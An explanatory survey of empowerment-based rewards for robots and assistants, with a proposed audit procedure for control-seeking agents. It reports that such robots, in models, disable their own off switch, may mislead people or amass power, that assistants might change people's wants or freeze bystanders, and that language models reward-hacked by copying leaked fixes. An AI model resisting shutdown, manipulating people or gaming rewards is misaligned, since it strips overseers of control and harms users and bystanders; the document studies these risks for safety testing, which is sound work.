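| Assumption about others when scoring a state | They push at random | They go straight on |
| Calculation | Linearised channel capacity | Count of distinct views |
| Order parameter | Near 0 | About 0.98 |

The flocks differ in the calculation, the laws of motion and the treatment of other agents as well as in the measured variables, so this comparison can't show that the measured variables caused the opposite results, though Shah and colleagues stress how much these matter. A fair test would keep one of the flocks and change only what its agents measure.

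Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, give a separate example in which alignment increases control. In their grid, each site points up or down and senses how far its four neighbours agree with it. A site has 1 bit of empowerment unless its neighbours are split two against two, when flipping doesn't change what it senses and its empowerment is zero. If the neighbours point at random, a split occurs 37.5% of the time and average empowerment is 0.625 bits. If they all point the same way, it is 1 bit. The sites don't choose their actions to gain empowerment, so the model shows where control is highest but not what control-seeking agents would do. Even so, it rules out a general forecast that such agents will avoid alignment.

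### What a test of one agent leaves open

All these results come from simulations with simple bodies and known rules of motion, so they are weak evidence about what a fleet of real robots would do. They are better evidence against assuming that a group of agents will behave like one tested alone, because the pendulums and the flocks are both counterexamples.

A group can also change long after it seems to have settled. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) put 1,000 agents on a grid. Each agent sensed how many others were nearby and moved towards the readings with the highest empowerment. The program updated the empowerment values after every million moves by the group, using all the data so far. Dense clusters, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring of agents, formed after about 60 updates and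 later faded. Another reorganisation began at around update 700. A test that stopped at update 600 would have missed it, even after about 600,000 moves per agent.

A few agents with a different aim can redirect others. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) gave a preferred direction to some members of a view-seeking flock of 50. Those with a weak preference stayed with the flock, and those with a very strong one left without the others. Those with an intermediate preference drew some of the others away, although the followers had no preferred direction and couldn't tell who did. An auditor who has approved a fleet of robots should therefore test it again before anyone adds a robot with a different objective.

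Agents in a group also have new things to control. Belikov points out that two agents can earn reward by exchanging arbitrary messages. If one agent has 256 possible messages and the other gives a different, predictable reply to each, the first has 8 bits of control, even though the messages accomplish nothing. Testing one agent alone can't reveal this behavior.

A developer with three models of robot needs only three trials to test each model alone, but could form 52 different fleets of two to five robots. The pendulum results suggest starting with fleets in which one robot is much stronger than another, then testing those in which the robots are about equal, because relative strength determined whether one agent held the other down.

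## Rewarding a person's control instead of the agent's own

A developer can keep the empowerment formula and change whose actions go into it. The robot still chooses what to do, but its reward measures, in bits, how much a person's actions determine what happens next. The stronger pendulum in the last section worked this way when it helped its weaker partner rise. Several researchers hope that this change makes the objective safe, because a robot rewarded for people's control has less reason to take that control away. Whether the objective is safe depends on whose control the reward counts and whether that control helps people get what they want.

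### Three channels between a person and a robot

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. A robot can't follow these laws unless it understands words such as "harm". Salge and Polani therefore replaced each law with a channel whose capacity a robot could calculate.

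| Channel | Law it stands in for | What the robot favours |
|---|---|---|
| Person's actions to person's sensors | Protect people | Removing things that limit the person |
| Person's actions to robot's sensors | Obey | Staying where the person can affect it |
| Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Preserve itself | Avoiding obstacles and shutdown |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, which lets them pass. It is low when the robot stands right beside them, because the robot is in the way. When the robot is far away, its position doesn't affect the person's empowerment.

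In another simulation, a safety system switches the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. A robot that maximises only its own empowerment keeps well away from the person. The second channel has its highest capacity at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot by stepping forward or let it run by stepping back. The robot's own empowerment starts to drop there, because control over its position passes from the robot to the person. Whether a robot rewarded for both channels stays close enough for the person to shut it down depends on how much weight the developer gives each one.

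Ranking the channels strictly, as Asimov ranked his laws, would not work. Some action nearly always raises the person's empowerment slightly, so the robot would almost never act on the other two channels. Salge and Polani describe a companion in a dungeon game that used a weighted sum of the three instead. When enemies threatened both it and the player, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a minor injury. It then killed the player's attacker, and finally its own. Saving itself first breaks Asimov's order, although a player might prefer a minor injury to losing the companion.

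These small simulations show that the formulas can produce recognisably helpful behaviour, but they are weak evidence of safety elsewhere. One limitation is a short planning horizon. A robot that looks a few steps ahead may stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would also resist any restriction that reduces people's options now, even if it preserves more later. Salge and Polani give environmental policy as an example.

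### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistants usually try to infer what a person wants, and they can get it wrong. The case for rewarding the person's control instead is that having more options helps with almost any long-term goal, so the assistant doesn't have to know which goal the person has.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method for larger environments. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, defined here as the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time. One learned representation predicts later states using the person's action, another predicts them without it, and the reward is the difference between their scores. If a person's step to the left makes a later state four times as likely, and that state occurs, the reward would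 be 2 bits if computed exactly.

Myers and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so it doesn't cover someone who is indifferent to most of what they could change.

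A wheelchair user who always heads for the front door has no effective empowerment, so the assistant gets no reward for clearing the hall. Potential empowerment would reward it for this, but estimating potential empowerment requires a model of what the person could do as well as a record of what the person actually does.

Either quantity gives the assistant a reason to stop people from using up their options. Suppose someone has enough money for one dinner and can choose any of eight restaurants or keep the money. They have nine possible outcomes, or 3.17 bits. Once they buy dinner, they no longer have those options. An assistant that is rewarded at every step for the person's empowerment has a reason to talk them out of dinner. A more capable one has a reason to change the person so that they no longer want dinner. It might also replace friendships with enforceable contracts if contracts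 gave people more reliable control over one another.

A developer could instead count people's empowerment only on a fixed date, such as ten years from now. The assistant would then have no reason to stop people from using up what they have after that date, but until then it would still gain by changing what they want. Another repair is to use a learned model of people's wants for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. A developer who does this accepts that control can't be the whole objective, and again has to infer what people want. That may be easier over short periods, since it is easier to predict what someone wants for dinner than what they will value in thirty years.

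It may also be hard to tell from an assistant's behaviour whether it is working to increase a person's control or its own. To help anyone, an assistant needs to keep running and gather resources. Early on, it may therefore act much like an agent that seeks control for itself, and a test for resource gathering would not distinguish the two.

### Penalising the agent's own control

A developer can also subtract the agent's own empowerment from a task reward:

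$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(s)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, which is meant to discourage a robot from collecting keys, tools and permissions that its task does not require.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for sorting parcels and has 3 bits of empowerment while it works. If $\lambda$ is above one third, the penalty for each step of work exceeds the reward, and the robot does best by shutting itself down. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the robot works, but it gains from destroying things that it could otherwise operate. For example, smashing the ten-setting dial from earlier would lower its empowerment and therefore its penalty. A developer who uses this penalty needs a separate rule against damage.

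### Bystanders

An assistant rewarded for one person's control may take control from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using random five-by-five grids that contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, earned a point and received a new goal elsewhere. The assistant could clear or block their way by moving boxes.

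One version of the assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and tried to help with it. Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's effective empowerment over each run and compared the total with the bystander's total when the assistant acted at random. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander's total was lower with the trained assistant. They used 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

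| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant could freeze people, the rate rose to 96% for the goal-inferring version and hardly changed for the empowerment version. Someone predicting from the assistant's abilities alone would probably have expected both versions to get worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment assistant had less to gain from freezing.

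The specific behaviour was just as hard to predict. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant could also pull boxes. It arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it, but results varied widely between training runs, and this did not seem to happen in all of them.

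The percentages don't measure how much control the bystanders lost, because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the definition is taken literally, about half of all layouts would count as disempowering even if the assistant's effects on the bystander were small and random. Rates of 27% to 56% are therefore weak evidence that maximising the user's empowerment tends to harm bystanders, though the 96% rate is hard to explain by chance.

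Whether the assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on what it is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box, even though the bystander would be just as stuck with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also proved that the bystander loses control overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. Checking this condition requires the trained assistant's policy, so an auditor can't use it to predict disempowerment before training.

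As a remedy, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these (96%), far more often than in the main test, so the layouts may not be typical. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly fewer points. A joint reward also requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander could take, which is difficult in a public place.

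### Control that serves no goal

Even an assistant that gives the right person more control may give them control over things they don't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how far control and success can come apart. A person in their model has one of $N$ possible goals, all equally likely, and the robot does not know which. Four quantities describe the person's situation:

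- *Goal attainment* is how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it.
- *Goal revelation* is how many bits an observer learns about the person's goal by watching what happens.
- *Directed information* is how many bits the person's actual actions contribute to what happens, counted step by step and given everything that has happened so far.
- Empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could achieve.

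If $G$ is the goal, $A$ the person's actions and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows from $s$, then

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

The number $B(s)$ is a minimum for goal revelation, calculated from goal attainment. If people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually work out the goal from the result. In the simplest case, where the average chance of failure is $P_e$ and no outcome satisfies two goals,

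$$B = \log_2 N - H(P_e) - P_e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $H(P_e)$ is the entropy of a gamble with that chance of failure. With two goals and a 10% failure rate, $B$ is 0.53 bits. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The third holds because the person's actual behaviour is one of the behaviours over which empowerment takes the maximum.

An assistant that maximises empowerment raises only the last term, and the other three can stay at zero. In the paper's example, a robot can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 512 possible sequences over the three steps, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person reach any one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none,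 which makes 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| Interface | Chance of reaching the goal | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 bits |
| Four reachable goals | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |

The empowerment-maximising robot provides the switches, and the person reaches none of their goals. Adding switches widens the gap without limit. These figures count the whole sequence of states, but the switches still score higher, at 6 bits to 2.32, if only the final state counts, as in the 2005 definition. The developer could leave the switches out of the measured variables, but would first have to know that they don't matter to the person, and the main attraction of the proposal was that developers wouldn't have to know such things.

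Rewarding goal revelation instead has another problem. Suppose a panel has two buttons, one for each lamp, and the person presses the button for the lamp they want. That lamp lights 90% of the time, and otherwise neither does. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If somebody swaps the wires, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because the lamps identify the goal as well as before, but the person never gets the lamp they want. An assistant that maximises revelation has no reason to prefer the correct wiring.

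This result assumes that the person's behaviour doesn't change. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get the right lamp again. The failure is therefore most serious where people can't learn the wiring, for example because each person uses the panel only once.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them, using 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. The same state had both the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. Revelation and the minimum $B$ agreed on the best state in 41.8%.

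The agreement was better than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small, since the state with the highest $B$ ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But these environments had no useless switches or swapped wires, so real interfaces could produce much larger disagreements. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

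Only high goal attainment guarantees that the other three quantities are high too. An operator can estimate a related minimum from logs, as a later section explains.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose rewarding attainment directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduced the measure, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version largely from axioms. The robot has a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how the person would behave under each. It does not try to work out which goal they actually have. If $C_g(s)$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ from state $s$, discounted for delay, their power is

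$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay has $\log_2 k$ bits. Several of the axioms behind the formula are easy to state:

- Renaming the goals does not change a person's power.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach does not change it either.
- Making a likely goal more likely, at the expense of an unlikely one, increases it.
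- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- Power adds up across independent situations.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply the formula above, with $\zeta$ greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$. Two certain goals are then worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

The bystander problem comes up when the robot combines several people's power. Heitzig and Potham use

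$$P(s) = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose a user and a bystander have 2 bits each, so that $P$ is 1 bit when $\xi$ is 1. If an assistant raises the user to 10 bits and cuts the bystander to 1, the sum of their bits rises from 4 to 11, but $P$ falls slightly, to 0.997. No gain for the user, however large, makes up for that loss. The robot's long-term objective then adds further penalties for uneven power over time and for uncertainty.

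### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out several predictions in small models, starting with how many options a robot should offer. An empowerment-maximising robot offers as many as it can, but people make more mistakes with longer menus. If a person chooses well but imperfectly, with a rationality of $\beta_h$, the best menu has about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

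options. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is 19 options, worth 2.40 bits if we leave out the discount, which is the same for every menu. A menu of 100 is worth 1.51 bits by this measure, although the person's empowerment would be 6.64 bits.

The best menu is still strange, because with 19 options this person gets the one they want only 53% of the time. More careful people get longer menus, and their success rate falls towards 50%. Many people would prefer five options and an 83% chance of getting the one they want. Raising $\zeta$ to 5 produces roughly that menu, so the choice of $\zeta$ needs as much scrutiny as the axioms.

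The robot should also ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount per step is 0.99, the best policy is to ask once before acting. This raises the discounted chance of a correct result from 89% to 96%. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because people also make mistakes when they confirm.

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people expect the worst response the robot has not ruled out. A button that could do anything is then useless to a person, so the robot can also increase their power by committing to what each button does.

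In the 2026 model, the robot usually keeps its pause button working, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily. It disables the pause button if people would press it too often or depend too heavily on the robot's help. For most parameter values, it also disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. A developer who wants a reliable off switch therefore has to keep it out of the robot's control.

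Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to reach, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. They offer these predictions without formal analysis and leave tests in large environments with real people to later work.

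The robot chooses actions with a softmax rule, like the one in the corridor example, because the measure may leave out something important. An auditor should therefore expect it sometimes to take an action that its objective does not rank highest.

The list of goals may matter most. The 2026 paper requires every state to belong to at least one goal but doesn't specify how finely the list divides the states. If it treats every setting of the seven useless switches as a separate goal, the 64 settings a person can reach in three steps count for up to 6 bits, and the robot again prefers the switches to the four goals that matter. If all the settings fall under a single goal, the switches add almost nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this measure could game the choice of goals. An auditor should therefore ask who wrote the list and whether the robot can change it.

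## Testing an agent before it is deployed

There seems to be no published procedure for auditing an agent rewarded for control. In research on training skills without a task, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) warns that methods that ignore the environment's context tend to produce dangerous skills, and *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) raises a similar concern. Both use people's preferences to steer training, but this doesn't provide a way to check the finished agent.

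The closest thing to a test without a task is designed for language models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives them multiple-choice questions about power in scenarios with no obvious task, and counts how often they pick the power-seeking answer. This test wouldn't work on a robot's policy, which turns sensor readings into movements and can't answer questions. Even for a language model, the answers are only indirect evidence of what it would do.

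The procedure below combines calculations from the empowerment formula with tests that researchers use on other reinforcement-learning agents. The combination is new and untested.

### Forbidden outcomes take the place of a task

Testers normally check whether an agent completes its task. A delivery robot that leaves a parcel on the wrong doorstep, for example, fails the test. A control-seeking agent has no task to complete, and its reward can be equally high whether its behavior is harmless or dangerous.

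Existing methods for testing agents depend heavily on the task, as *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows. They typically look for situations where the agent earns little reward, because low reward often goes with failure. This stops working once an agent is trained well enough to earn a high reward nearly everywhere. The paper's method instead begins with the hardest versions of the task, such as a frozen lake with more holes or a pole that starts out moving faster. A control-seeking agent has no task to make harder, so this method doesn't apply to it directly.

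The auditor therefore has to write down forbidden outcomes before running any tests. Each should be a condition that a program can check from the log, such as "spends more than ten seconds in bay 4" rather than "blocks the fire exit", which people could argue about afterwards. People who work in the building should help write the list, because the reward formula contains no information about what matters to them. An outcome that nobody thought of will pass every automatic check, so a person should also review what the agent did.

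| Step | Basis | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the specification and list forbidden outcomes | New | What the reward counts and what it ignores | What the agent will do |
| 2. Calculate control exactly in a small model and list ties | New as an audit step | Which states the objective favours and where it has no preference | Whether the trained agent goes to those states |
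| 3. Vary the measured variables, horizon, noise and seed | New as an audit step | Which predictions depend on choices the developer could easily change | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| 4. Run every skill and catalogue the outcomes | Adapted from research on skill discovery | What each skill usually does, with a limit on its failure rate | Very rare failures, or the behaviour of untested codes |
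| 5. Score the runs by measures independent of the reward | Published for control-seeking agents | Whether a high reward comes with a real change in the world | Harm that nobody measures |
| 6. Search for rare failures with an adversary | Published for agents with tasks | That a failure exists and how it begins | That no failure exists |
| 7. Change the environment and repeat | Published, except for the way of choosing the changes | Whether the results hold in the new environments | What happens in any other environment |

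### A hypothetical warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot moves crates in a warehouse. It first follows a state-seeking policy to wherever it estimates it has the most control, then runs one of 64 skills. The auditor models a single aisle with seven bays. Bays 2 and 6 each hold one crate on a four-level rack, and a fire exit opens onto bay 4. In one step, the robot can stay put, move one bay, or set the crate in its bay to any level.

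For step 1, according to the specification, the reward measures control over the levels of the two crates, three steps ahead. The robot's own position doesn't count, so the reward has no term for or against standing in front of the exit. The auditor puts "more than ten seconds in bay 4" at the top of the forbidden list.

Step 2 is to count the reachable outcomes. From bay 4, the robot has just enough time to reach one crate or the other and move it to one of three new levels. It can also leave both alone, which makes seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits. From any other bay it can reach only one crate in time, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. Bay 4, where the fire exit is, therefore scores highest in the aisle.

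The same count at other horizons gives the following values in bits. Bays 5 to 7 mirror bays 3 to 1.

| Horizon | Bay 1 | Bay 2 (crate) | Bay 3 | Bay 4 (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 4.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

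The exit is the worst place at two steps, the best at three and the worst again at seven. At four, five and eight steps it ties with other bays, and the auditor should list each tie as a case where the robot may block the exit. Even at three steps, the starting position matters if the robot only moves to the best neighbouring bay. From bay 3 it moves directly in front of the exit, but from bay 1 the bays it can reach next are equally good.

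For step 3, the auditor changes one choice at a time and records whether the prediction flips.

| Change from the three-step model | Best place in the aisle |
|---|---|
| None | Bay 4, the exit |
| Horizon of two steps | Any bay except the exit |
| Horizon of six steps | Bay 2 or 6, at a crate |
| The robot's position also counts | Bay 2 or 6, at a crate |
| Half of all attempts to set a crate fail | Bay 2 or 6, at a crate |

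In the last row, control falls to 1.56 bits beside a crate and 1.32 bits at the exit. The order reverses because the robot has time for three attempts if it starts beside a crate, but only one if it starts at the exit. The exit remains the best place as long as no more than about 26% of attempts fail, so the auditor would want to know how often the real gripper slips.

The prediction that the robot will stay within reach of at least one crate holds in every row of the table, but the prediction about the exit does not. The developer's choice of a six-step horizon is not enough to make the robot safe, because a later change to that setting, or a poor estimate of control, could send the robot back to the exit. The auditor should ask for a safeguard that keeps it out of bay 4 under the conditions in every row.

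The small model can't show the effect of the random seed, because measuring that effect requires separate training runs. As calculated earlier, five runs would usually miss a problem that appears in one run out of 20.

### How many runs each skill needs

Step 4 tests the trained robot rather than the model. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* is the nearest precedent. It samples 1,000 skills in rooms with hazards and plots the agent's path for each, as well as the box's path in rooms that have a box to push. An auditor needs a catalogue that also records, for every run, the code, the starting state, the time spent in each bay, the final crate levels and any forbidden outcome.

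If a skill fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a robot completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the starting state for each is drawn separately from the conditions the robot will meet in use. If the robot and its surroundings are deterministic, 300 repeats from one starting state count as a single run.

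Giving each of the 64 skills 300 runs is not enough to vouch for all of them together. If every skill failed 1% of the time, about three of the 64 would still get through 300 runs without a failure. To have 95% confidence in all the limits at once, the auditor can divide the 5% among the skills, which leaves 0.078% for each:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/64)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 712$$

That makes 45,568 runs in all. At one minute per run, one robot would need about 32 days of continuous testing.

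An auditor could save time by running 300 tests in total, each with a randomly chosen skill. If none of them fails, that limits the failure rate of the mixture to 1%, which is useful if the robot will also choose its skills at random but much less useful if an operator will choose them. The operator might rely on a skill that fails one time in five. Such a skill adds only 0.3 percentage points to the mixture's failure rate, and there is a 39% chance that 300 random tests would include no failure of that skill.

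The developer must also not keep retraining the robot until a version happens to pass. A version with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer produces 20 such versions and tests each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every version tested.

Many agents don't have a finite list of skills to test. The robots that Ji and colleagues trained take a continuous code, a direction drawn from a sphere, so no number of tests can cover every code. If 0.1% of the codes cause failures, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing all of them. Testing a grid of codes doesn't solve this, because two neighbouring codes could send the robot around opposite sides of an obstacle. The simplest remedy is to restrict the deployed robot to a fixed list of codes and test each one.

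In step 5, the auditor scores the same runs by measures that don't come from the reward. Ji and colleagues did this with the ant's distance from the centre and the achievements in Craftax-Classic. In the warehouse, the measures could be the number of crates moved, the seconds spent in each bay and the largest force on anything the robot touched. If a skill earns a high reward without moving a crate, the robot may have found tiny movements that the classifier can tell apart.

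### Searching for rare failures

A 1% limit on the failure rate may be far too high. If the robot runs a skill 200 times a day, a 1% failure rate means two failures a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the skill fails no more than once a year would take about 219,000 runs without a failure. Step 6 is therefore a deliberate search for failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed the approach in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) using two simulated agents: a humanoid that had to stay standing and a racing car that had to avoid the walls. The typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

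Such an agent fails too rarely for a program to learn what its failures have in common. Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, and Uesato and colleagues used those:

1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes from training, when the agent was weaker.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted probability for the finished agent.
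4. Run the finished agent from there, and repeat with a new draw until it fails.

In the median case, this adversary found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. For the car, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the adversary. Replaying the starts that had led to failures in training was often quicker than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

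The search finds failures but does not measure how often they happen. For that, the auditor draws risky starts more often than they occur in use and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

Here $P(x_t)$ is how often start $x_t$ occurs in use, $Q(x_t)$ is how often the test draws it, and $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one start in 100 has a trolley parked near the warehouse exit, and the robot blocks the exit in 4% of those cases and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.04%, so random testing finds one failure in 2,500 runs on average. If half of 1,000 test runs begin with the trolley there, the auditor can expect 20 failures. Each has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $20 \times 0.02/1000$, or 0.04%, which matches the true rate.

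With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The estimate is right on average even if the failure predictor is poor, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being drawn. But if the predictor overlooks some dangerous starts, a test of limited length will often underestimate the failure rate.

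The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in the same ways as its earlier versions, which is doubtful for a control-seeking agent. The agent in Crafter built its house early in training, and a later version that has learned to make tools may cause problems that no earlier version could. The warehouse auditor should add the skill code to the network's inputs, label an episode as a failure if any forbidden outcome occurs, and keep some of the budget for random tests.

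More recent methods also learn from new failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to rank situations by risk, ran the robot in the risky ones, and used the results to improve both the robot's policy and the ranking. They repeated this for six rounds with a four-legged robot and 17 rounds with a robot arm, both in simulation. Because each round uses the current policy, the ranking can pick up failures that earlier versions of the policy didn't have. They used the method to repair robots rather than audit them, and they caution that the network's scores are rankings, not probabilities.

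*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies similar sampling to language models that almost never fail. The method starts from the failures already found, shifts the sampling towards similar cases, and repeats. It also mixes in ordinary cases so that no single result gets an enormous weight. If ordinary cases make up 10% of the draws, no weight can exceed 10. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this way of learning where to sample for their humanoid because it fell only once in every 110,000 episodes, which would leave too few failures to start from. The method suits an auditor who has already seen several failures.

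Lin and colleagues recommend spreading tests evenly when the auditor doesn't know where the agent might fail. Suppose a crate's weight can vary from 0 to 1, and the auditor has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test should be at 1, the point furthest from any earlier test, and the one after that at 0.5. Their full method reduced the testing needed by more than half compared with random tests. Part of that reduction may come from knowing which tasks are hard, so an auditor of a control-seeking agent shouldn't expect the full reduction.

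### Changing the building and starting again

All these limits and estimates apply only to the environment the auditor tested in. In step 7, the auditor changes that environment, using the small model to help decide how.

Suppose the auditor tested the warehouse robot with the crates in bays 2 and 7. With a three-step horizon, the robot can reach exactly one crate in time from any bay, so every bay offers 2 bits and the robot has no particular reason to go to the exit. If the second crate is moved one bay closer, to bay 6, the exit becomes the best place in the aisle. If it is moved to bay 5, the exit ties with bay 3 for best. Thousands of runs without a problem in the first layout would be weak evidence about how the robot would behave in either of the others.

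Ji and colleagues tested each trained agent in 128 randomly varied environments. Such tests cover the kinds of variation that the designer built in. An auditor should also test the changes that reverse a prediction in the small model, even if they look minor to people in the building. Adding a second robot also changes the environment, since other agents can alter how much control the first one has.

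### Auditing the record of training

Developers of large language models already audit recorded runs, or *trajectories*, during reinforcement learning to find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. An agent rewarded for control has no task, but it can exploit errors in the estimate of its control, and developers can use much of the same method to audit it.

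Xiaomi's report on its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) models describes audits before and during training. Some of the coding tasks asked a model to repair a fault in an old version of a program, and early models sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the repair. Before training, Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the test environments and then had a separate "hack agent" search for any that remained. Xiaomi repeated this cycle until the hack agent found no more weaknesses. During training, Xiaomi regularly checked trajectories for new tricks, and a grading model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

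That figure counts only hacks the checks detected, so the true share could be higher. Xiaomi kept auditing during training because a changing model may find shortcuts the first search missed. A developer of a control-seeking agent has the same reason to keep searching for forbidden outcomes while the policy changes.

Xiaomi also used trajectories to check the rewards. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged each solution and compared its judgment with the reward. Disagreements pointed to faulty tests. The warehouse auditor could similarly pick out runs in which the estimated control was high but no crate moved.

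*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. Programs checked for technical breakdowns, signs of known tricks, and impossible records, such as a session with two final results. The developers also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had produced. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

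The last two checks would be especially useful for testing a control-seeking agent. A contrastive estimate has a ceiling set by its batch size, so many runs with almost exactly that value would suggest that the estimate had hit its limit. The runs with the highest estimates are also the ones in which an agent is most likely to be exploiting an error.

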